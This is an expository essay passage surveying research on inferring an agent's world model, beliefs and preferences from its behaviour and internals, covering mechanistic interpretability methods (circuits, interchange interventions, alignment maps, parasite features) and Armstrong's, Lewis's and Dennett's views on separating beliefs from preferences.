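The result requires long sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. To choose well, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. The thermostat's behaviour reveals even less, since its policy doesn't take goals as an input.

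Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. One extension covers agents that choose at random. It requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent with a rate that high could toss a coin between red and blue every time and reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For the same probability of 0.5 and failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.19 for 25 attempts and 0.013 for 2,500.

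The other extension covers environments that the agent can't fully see, even those where every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to find its way around. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the boiler and press the ignition as often as necessary, and since there is no time limit, wandering works as well as any other strategy. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it has to judge which outcome is more likely.

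This works only because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If they refer to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an investigator could recover in less extreme cases. He also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

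Cifuentes also reduces what the agent must be able to do. The original proof uses goals with many acceptable sequences, such as seven successes in ten attempts, which can come in 120 different orders. Cifuentes shows that if the agent doesn't choose at random, goals with only two acceptable sequences are enough, such as "ten successes in a row or three failures in a row". The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

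Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a general agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose a robot runs on an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An investigator could work out the probability of 0.7 from the point where the entries change from blue to red, but that number might not appear anywhere in the table. The robot never plans, and no separate part of the table predicts whether the boiler will light. The theorem applies to this robot as much as to one with a simulator inside, because it establishes only that an agent can't behave this well over such a range of goals unless it carries the information in some form.

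The procedure recovers the actual environment, which could differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, we can measure its competence against its own model. If that model were true, the agent's chance of success would have to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The same procedure then returns that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't also be evidence that the agent has one.

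Their main advantage over inverse reinforcement learning is that an investigator can measure competence, whereas she has to assume a planner. But the measurement also relies on some assumptions. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, and the investigator normally can't know how well that one would do unless she already has a model of the environment. Without a model, she might see the robot fail at half its tasks and not know whether it was incompetent or the tasks were hard.

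### Predicting an agent in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an investigator who knows an agent's goal and much of what it believes often can't predict what it will do outside the environment where she has observed it. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and that it chooses whatever is best according to this model. They also assume grounding, which means that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the observed environment.

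In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure also matters. The probabilities in the example come to this for every ten patients:

| Patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with good blood pressure | 2 | 4 |
| 6 with poor blood pressure | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Treatment 1 did better among the four patients whose blood pressure was already good, but it may not do better among the other six, who may differ from those four in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness. The data only cover how those six respond to treatment when their blood pressure is poor, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond when taking the second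 drug.

Among the four patients, treatment 1 has an advantage of two recoveries, or 0.2 when averaged over all ten patients. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would cure all of the other six and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. It could therefore believe that treatment 1's total advantage is anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the investigator can't rule out either choice. If nine patients in ten had started with good blood pressure and the advantage among them were still 0.2, the remaining patient could reduce the total only to 0.1, and the investigator could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

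Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens if the assumptions are weaker:

| Assumption | Possible advantage of treatment 1, according to the AI |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the observed environment are exactly right, and the investigator knows its goal | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs are slightly wrong | about −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues a substitute goal, which it counts as achieved in at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
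| The AI pursues a goal with no known connection to recovery | −1 to 1 |

The last range contains every possible value, so the observations are useless for prediction if the investigator has no idea what the AI wants. They are equally useless if the AI learns that something about the patients will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can then be ruled out, however much behaviour the investigator has seen. She can make better predictions if she has observed the AI in several environments, or knows something about which causes affect which outcomes.

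An observer cannot infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the environment where she observed it. By one standard, an AI's decisions are fair if a patient would have done equally well had he belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, and also with one that believes they are very unfair.

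Beliefs about harm are slightly easier to infer. Treatment 1 cures all four patients with good blood pressure, so it harms none of them. Among the six with poor blood pressure, each treatment cures two. The AI may believe that both treatments would cure the same two people, so that giving everyone treatment 1 harms nobody. Or it may believe that they would cure different people, in which case two of the ten patients miss a recovery that treatment 2 would have given them. Choosing treatment 1 makes sense on either view. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which view the AI holds, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments and compare the results.

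## What do a neural network's weights leave unknown about its algorithm?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have complete access to a neural network's weights and activations, and try to infer its algorithm from them. Neuroscientists would love to have such access to a brain, but it isn't clear how much they would learn from it.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers already understand. The chip, the MOS 6502, was the processor in the Apple I, and Atari's games console used an almost identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all its connections, so a simulator could reproduce the state of every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

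Engineering students learn to describe such a chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals, which might make the arithmetic unit add the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to a description like this.

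They first used an algorithm to group the transistors by their connections. It found several types, including one that stores the chip's state and one that controls access to the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a complicated mixture of local and larger-scale wiring. Next, they disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games. Each belongs to something simple, such as an adder, that a particular game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

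Jonas and Kording's results were true, and some were even causal, but they didn't explain the chip in terms of registers, adders and instructions. Jonas and Kording thought they might have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something similar by studying a network on one narrow task.

### Finding a circuit and interpreting it

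*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two strategies. The first is to find the part of the network that produces a behaviour and then interpret that part. The second is to guess the algorithm and then look for it in the network.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. An investigator who starts with the circuit works roughly like this:

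1. She chooses a behaviour and a set of inputs that bring it out.
2. She removes or alters components to see which ones affect the behaviour, and keeps those as the circuit.
3. She runs the circuit by itself and measures the circuit error, which is the fraction of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's.
4. She works out what each remaining component computes, for example by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly.

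The thermostat network computes max(0, 21 − x) − max(0, 20 − x). Without the unit that contains the 20, its outputs from 18 to 24 degrees are 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If the outputs have to match exactly, the circuit error is 2/7. But if the heater comes on whenever the output is above ½, the error is zero, because the remaining unit is above ½ at the same readings as the full network. So whether the removed unit belongs to the circuit depends on what the investigator counts as the behaviour.

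To interpret a circuit, the investigator needs a mapping from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if running a step of the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

Here is a small network for XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

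$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One consistent mapping treats h₁ as "at least one" (true if its activation is 1 or 2) and h₂ as "both" (true if its activation is 1). The output is then "at least one, but not both". She couldn't also treat h₁ as "both" by counting only an activation of 2 as true. Both variables would then be false when neither input is 1 and when exactly one is, so the algorithm couldn't give those two cases different outputs.

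Consistency doesn't determine the last step, though. The output could also be "'both' and 'at least one' have different values", which is right for all four inputs. The two descriptions disagree only when "both" is true and "at least one" is false, and no input produces that combination. Some of the rival interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list differ in this way.

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so it may have no simple interpretation. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, called features, most of which are zero for any one input. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ, and adding up the directions in proportion to the features should approximately reproduce h. A typical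 version learns by minimising

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A researcher then reads the texts that produce a large value of a feature and labels it. Training makes the features compact and accurate, but it doesn't test whether the later layers of the language model use them as separate variables.

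### Proposing an algorithm and looking for it

The investigator can also write down an algorithm first, choose a place in the network for each of its variables, and test her choice with interchange interventions. For each test, she picks two inputs, a base and a source. She runs the network on the source and records the activations that are supposed to hold one variable. Then she runs it on the base, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of all base-source pairs for which the outputs agree.

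This test can distinguish the two descriptions of the XOR network. Outputs above ½ count as 1 and all others as 0. Suppose both inputs are 1 in the base and 0 in the source. The investigator keeps h₂ = 1 from the base and pastes in h₁ = 0 from the source, so the network outputs −2, which counts as 0. "At least one, but not both" also gives 0 after the swap, but "the two variables have different values" gives 1. Over all 16 pairs, the first description has an accuracy of 1 and the second 15/16. No experiment with ordinary inputs and outputs could have shown this difference.

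More than one algorithm can have perfect accuracy. Another algorithm for XOR adds the inputs and checks whether the total is 1. If the investigator assigns the total to h₁ and h₂ together, swapping both units always transfers the total from the source, so this algorithm also has an accuracy of 1. Arguably, both descriptions are correct and one is more detailed.

Networks often spread a variable over many units. For example, a heating controller might store the sum and the difference of the room and wall temperatures. Neither number is the room temperature, but half the sum plus half the difference is. If the room is at 20 degrees and the walls are at 16 in the base, the controller stores 36 and 4. If the room is at 24 in the source, swapping in only the room temperature means storing 40 and 8. The investigator converts the stored numbers to room and wall temperatures, changes the room temperature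 and converts back. Distributed alignment search uses gradients to train this conversion, called an alignment map, until the interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm would produce.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case where the choice of coordinates mattered. A network had learned to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and others looked for this algorithm in the network in 2024. They couldn't find it by assigning its variables to sets of individual units, but they did find it after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

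### Counting a small network's explanations

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues checked whether the usual tests justify assuming there is only one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR. They tried every possible circuit, and for each one with zero error they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates. Separately, they took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for every placement of each algorithm's variables that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

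| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly? | 85 |
| How many consistent interpretations does each circuit have? | 535.8 on average |
| How many of the two candidate algorithms align perfectly? | both |
| In how many ways can the two algorithms be placed in the network? | 159 |

The explanation therefore wasn't unique in any of the four respects. The circuits alone had a total of 45,543 interpretations, which is an undercount because it leaves out gates spread over several units.

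When the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which learn many tasks, also have fewer explanations, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

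The researchers also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could combine with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These counts may exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, the researchers tested 56 logical formulas and found four that aligned perfectly. One formula labels a pair of units "at least one" and "not both". Another labels the same units "neither" and "both", which only swaps true and false. The other two formulas add a step that makes no logical difference. The location of a variable is harder to determine, because two units could each hold "at least one". An engineer who wanted to disable that variable would need to know whether to change one unit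 or both.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, provided that it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Armstrong makes a similar point with his example from quantum mechanics. The reply works when the explanations make the same predictions about everything the investigator might do. But two explanations can match on every test so far and still predict different results if she removes a unit or trains the network further, which gives her a practical reason to find out which is right.

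Another reply is to set stricter requirements for explanations. In the experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to pick out a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. They suggest that an explanation should cover all of the network's states, and that researchers should give a causal reason for every component they leave out.

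Researchers could also be stricter about where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show this, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). Constructive causal abstraction is a stricter notion that gives each variable its own separate block of the network's variables. But if these blocks have to consist of individual units, the test rejects the comparison algorithm in Geiger's network, because that algorithm appeared only after a rotation. A demanding standard may rule out every explanation, including the one researchers would want to keep.

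A third reply is that rival explanations may be equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to state what it is. Given two networks, M and N, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If M and N share an algorithm, each result should occur about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If each network is always more similar to its own variant, the score is 0.

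They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also seems to measure how similar two algorithms are.

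Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification. In this task, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit, while Pythia models of every size share a different one. The scores agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. For this task, then, a researcher could study the Pythia model with about 160 million weights and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models looked unexpectedly similar to GPT-2, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. Their method also requires knowing which parts of a language model lie outside the circuit, and the XOR experiments suggest that there can be many ways to draw that boundary.

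### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map to linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction (the theory behind these alignments) requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under a few assumptions:

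- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- every layer's activations are different for different inputs;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can output activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. So someone could claim that a thermostat's network runs on a lookup table when the table is in the map.

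Researchers have found such maps in experiments. For the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps aligned well in the early layers and worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. More complex maps aligned almost perfectly in every layer, so they no longer indicated a location. The alignment accuracy was above 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

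The researchers also used Pythia models on indirect object identification. The algorithm they tested works out which of two patterns the names follow and picks the name accordingly. It aligned perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the algorithm seems to have come from the map. One Pythia model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training. Linear maps gave near-perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

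In the task with pairs of objects, one candidate algorithm failed to align. It copies the first object and does everything else in the next step, and its accuracy stayed around 50% for every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

They call the resulting choice a dilemma. If an investigator allows only linear maps, she may miss variables that the network stores in some other way. If she allows any map, she learns nothing from a perfect alignment. Researchers have found non-linear variables in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some of these networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable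 in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable choice for now, but an investigator who uses them is assuming that networks store information linearly.

### False variables in linear maps

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that correctly makes verbs singular or plural to match their subjects. Adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. However, a linear map can combine this unit and the direction that controls the verb into one variable. When an investigator replaces this variable's value with its value from a sentence about a woman, the difference in gender also moves the activations along the verb's direction, and the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to follow the rule "feminine subjects take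 plural verbs", which it has never used.

Real language models don't need the extra unit. The researchers found a parasite feature of this kind in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This example wouldn't mislead anyone, because English verbs plainly don't depend on gender. But they found a more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, when it added two-digit numbers. A natural guess is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map aligned with it well, which would count as a success by the usual standard.

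To check the result, they moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving activations along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, a single direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb.

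The researchers then removed the two-dimensional space from the model. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random spaces of the same size. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model relied on this space for carrying. This is strong evidence that it did not, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders could introduce a similar error by merging unrelated directions into one feature.

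### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and its consequence that nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, implementing a computation is trivial. Geiger and colleagues count even a very complicated map as implementation, because it gives an investigator real control over the network. But they don't think every implementation gives a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tested, or after more training.

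An investigator can test a proposed explanation of how a network works by changing something that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and the proposed explanation is that she judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. She should then also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation describes at best how she handles faces.

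Testing a map on examples that differ in kind from its training examples can help expose maps that do too much of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with those names, but its accuracy was low when the names were different, so testing on held-out examples of the same kind hadn't been enough.

Linear maps have passed a harder test of this kind on language models. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others used them in 2025 to locate causal variables and then predicted how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, the original question might be whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour in cases where other methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered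 correctly when it had matched the new input to an algorithm it already had. An investigator can't get this result by fitting the map more closely to the original questions. But if two algorithms would give the same answers on the altered questions, she still can't tell which one the model runs.

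## What makes one part of an agent a belief and another a preference?

The thermostat's program stores the sensor's reading in m1, 21 in m2 and the difference in m3, and it turns the heater on when the difference is positive. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that even an investigator who understands every step of this program can't establish from it alone that m1 is the thermostat's belief about the room and m2 is its preference, though that interpretation seems obvious.

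### Moving the tags

The investigator could swap the tags, so that m2 is the belief and m1 the preference. At a reading of 19, the thermostat then believes that the room is at 21 degrees, wants it to be at 19, and turns the heater on. Its behaviour makes sense at every reading if it also believes that the heater cools the room, and looks absurd only if we assume that it knows what heaters do. Armstrong also labels a module "Tuna" to show that if a tag is only a mark on a box, any other mark could replace it.

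She could also redraw the boundaries between modules, or let one module absorb nearly everything:

| Tagging | Belief | Preference | Action selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | m1 | m2 | the subtraction and the test |
| Swapped | m2 | m1 | the same lines, in an agent that thinks heaters cool rooms |
| Regrouped | m1, m2 and m3 together: "the room is this many degrees too cold" | the zero in the test m3 > 0 | the output commands |
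| Huge action selector | a wire that carries the reading | a wire that makes no difference | everything else |
| Huge preference | a wire that carries the reading | everything that works out "I want the heater on" | a wire to the heater |

The last two rows closely resemble two agents from Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs, one whose planner ignores its reward and one that wants to do whatever it does. Armstrong points out that these taggings are simpler to describe than a reasonable one, because nobody has to specify where three separate modules begin and end. An investigator who prefers simple descriptions will therefore tend to choose them.

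### Structural assumptions

To rule out such taggings, the investigator needs structural assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. One almost trivial assumption is that both take in information and both feed the action selector. This excludes some diagrams, but if the thermostat has a dial for the set temperature, m1 and m2 both meet the requirement and she can still swap their tags.

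Armstrong's example of a more useful assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. He suggests one might measure this by how much information the agent's observations put into each module. If the seven readings are equally likely, m1 carries log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits of information about the current reading, while m2 carries none. On this assumption, m2 must be the preference, so the swap is ruled out.

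But the huge action selector passes this test, because its belief wire carries 2.8 bits and its preference wire carries none, as the assumption requires. To exclude it, the investigator must also assume that a change in an agent's preferences should change what the agent does.

The assumption also gives wrong answers for some ordinary devices. Suppose the sensor always reads one degree too high, and the program corrects for this by subtracting a stored value of 1. That value never changes, but it is more naturally a belief about the sensor than a preference. Or suppose the owner keeps adjusting the set temperature from her phone while the room's temperature barely moves. The set temperature then changes faster than the reading, so the assumption would give m1 and m2 the wrong tags.

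Armstrong doesn't expect any single assumption to be enough. He wants an account of preferences so detailed that only something that is clearly a preference fits it. For people, he would add judgements, for example that a particular behaviour shows a bias, that red faces and shouting denote anger, or that personal crises accompany sudden changes in preferences. He also wants the method to tolerate some departures from an ideal agent, in which observations never change preferences. In a real brain, a stray neuron might let them do so, or two modules might share the same memory.

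### Can observation supply the assumptions?

Armstrong claims that someone has to add these assumptions explicitly, because observation can give an investigator white-box knowledge at most. Experiments on the thermostat can't replace the assumptions, because all the taggings describe the same program and so predict the same result for every experiment, including experiments on its internals. For example, if the investigator changes m2 from 21 to 23, the heater comes on at a reading of 22. This is what should happen if m2 is what the thermostat wants. It is also what should happen if the tags are swapped, so that the thermostat now believes the room is at 23, wants it at 22, and turns on the heater to cool it. By contrast, an intervention can sometimes tell rival circuits in a neural network apart.

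So his claim is right, but it may be less troubling than it sounds. An anatomist must know what a pump is before she can learn from measurements that a heart is one. Similarly, an investigator must supply the meaning of "preference" before she can use an agent's behaviour and internals to determine which part fits it. Whether m2 changes more slowly than m1, for example, is a fact she can check.

The investigator doesn't have to write out that meaning by hand either. People often talk about what they and others want, and an AI system can learn from text how they use the word "want". She would still have to tell the system to rely on that usage when it labels someone's brain or behaviour, but the instruction could be as short as "take this collection of psychology research as roughly true". Armstrong's claim leaves open how much the investigator has to supply, which seems to be the more important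 question in practice.

### Preferences outside the program

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that only onlookers compute preferences. If so, some agents may have no module to tag. For example, the thermostat's neural network outputs max(0, 21 − x) − max(0, 20 − x). If the heater comes on whenever the output is above ½, it switches at 20.5 degrees. An onlooker can calculate 20.5 from the weights and call it the thermostat's preferred minimum, but no unit in the network holds that number.

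The same commenter noticed that anyone can create the missing module by writing a program that behaves the same way but also calculates the agent's "preferences" and immediately deletes them. Finding a part whose value matches the onlooker's calculation is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a preference module, unless other parts of the agent use that value.

Another objection was that simplicity might favour the right division after all. Programs with reusable modules are often shorter than programs full of copied code, and modules are simple to specify. The objector's example was a hockey game, in which the teams switch sides at the start of the second period. The switch is much easier to describe if a team's preferences are separate from the rest of its algorithm, because only the preferences have to change.

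Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else. He said people find it easy to separate out preferences because they have a theory of mind, and an agent without one might not. He conceded that the separation might be simple for such an agent too, and thought this was worth investigating empirically.

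The hockey example shows another gap in the objection. The part that changes is which net the players shoot at. We could label that part a preference for getting the puck into the left-hand net, or a belief that the opponents' net is on the left, with the preference for winning unchanged. A short description may well put that part in its own module without showing which label is right.

### Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

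How much information an investigator has to supply depends on how neatly people's minds divide up. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few structural assumptions are enough for an algorithm to model human theory of mind and sort a brain into plausible modules. The investigator might label one case of anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) as a bias and add that people are at least weakly rational. The algorithm would then infer the other biases. Armstrong suspects, without a formal proof, that if any one of preferences, biases and theory of mind is easy to deduce, the other two are too.

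In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that an algorithm can't tell them apart even with many examples. Hindsight bias and racial bias have little in common with anchoring, and some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble each other. For example, a manager's racial bias might look like a preference about whom to hire. An algorithm that had learned about biases from examples of anchoring could easily record the manager's bias as a value.

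Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system that mistakes a human irrationality for a preference may optimise for it. They also see a danger in labelling the two correctly, because a system that knows which of our habits are irrational can exploit them.

A little evidence supports the optimistic scenario. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers used carefully worded prompts and a standard method for finding the directions in which these numbers vary most, and extracted information about human wellbeing from models that had received no specific training on it. Such models may already contain some of what an algorithm would need to understand preferences. However, the researchers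 were looking for a concept they had chosen in advance, and representing how pleasant a situation is for people isn't the same as separating their preferences from their biases.

Extra evidence could also reduce the number of assumptions. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists one approach to the planner-reward problem that examines the planner's internal structure, which for people means looking inside the brain. A commenter on Armstrong's work proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone who eats crisps at midnight may disapprove of it in the morning. Her preferences should influence both the eating and the disapproval, so a conflict between them may reveal a bias. The comparison alone doesn't show which one the bias affected, and the commenter expected to need some labelled examples anyway.

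### Radical interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson named a similar problem "radical interpretation" in 1973, and David Lewis gave a well-known statement of it the following year, as Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and nothing else about him in particular, and must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on, while Lewis's can also use the facts about his brain and so starts with even more than white-box access.

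Chalmers describes a version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts with the algorithm, its current state and the relevant facts about its environment. This is close to Armstrong's step from white-box to structured white-box knowledge.

Lewis's answer relies on constraints that any good interpretation must satisfy. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls a principle of charity, is roughly that Karl should believe and want what we would if we had his life history. The swapped thermostat acts for good reasons only if it believes that heaters cool rooms, and nothing in its history would lead us to that belief.

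These constraints play the same role as structural assumptions, but Lewis took them from our common-sense theory of persons, which he thought defined what beliefs and desires are. He was also confident that they would leave little room for different interpretations. If someone showed him two perfect but very different interpretations of Karl, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, and Armstrong's degenerate agents give us good reason to doubt that the constraints people usually write down are complete.

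Charity is also risky when the agent isn't human. An AI system's history is so unlike ours that it is hard to say what we would want in its place. Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may differ greatly from ours, but expects them to obey some version of the rule that an agent does what it believes will bring about what it desires. He thinks this rule is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

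### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and desires to an agent without looking inside it, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises. We can predict a system by taking the physical stance and applying the laws of physics, or by taking the design stance and assuming that it works as its designer intended. We can also take the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

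As a rule of thumb, we attribute to a system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If people are discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television, we should expect those who care only about AI to remember the conversation and those who care only about football to remember the score. When attributing desires, we start with what almost everyone wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. We then adjust for the ways the system falls short of perfect rationality.

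Dennett thought that beliefs were objective, but that we can discern them only by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, and can confirm them only by the success of those predictions. We hardly need this stance for a thermostat, because the rule "the heating comes on below 21 degrees" predicts its behaviour as well as any account of its desires. We do need it for a chess program, because few people could predict the program's moves by tracing its code, but anyone who plays chess can guess that it will try to save its queen.

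However, Rohin Shah objected to jbkjr that the stance may predict a system's behaviour well in every situation so far without giving us a reason to expect it to do so in a new one. This matters because arguments about the dangers of AI are often about new situations. jbkjr replied that we could require the attributed beliefs and desires to predict behaviour in new situations too, but agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

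In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. Dennett's interpreter wants to predict people, but Armstrong wants to know their preferences so that an AI system can satisfy them, and accounts that predict equally well can disagree about what those preferences are. People tend to agree about each other's preferences because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. The same machinery led people to explain thunder as the anger of Thor. This explanation seemed simple to them, but for a machine without empathy, an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

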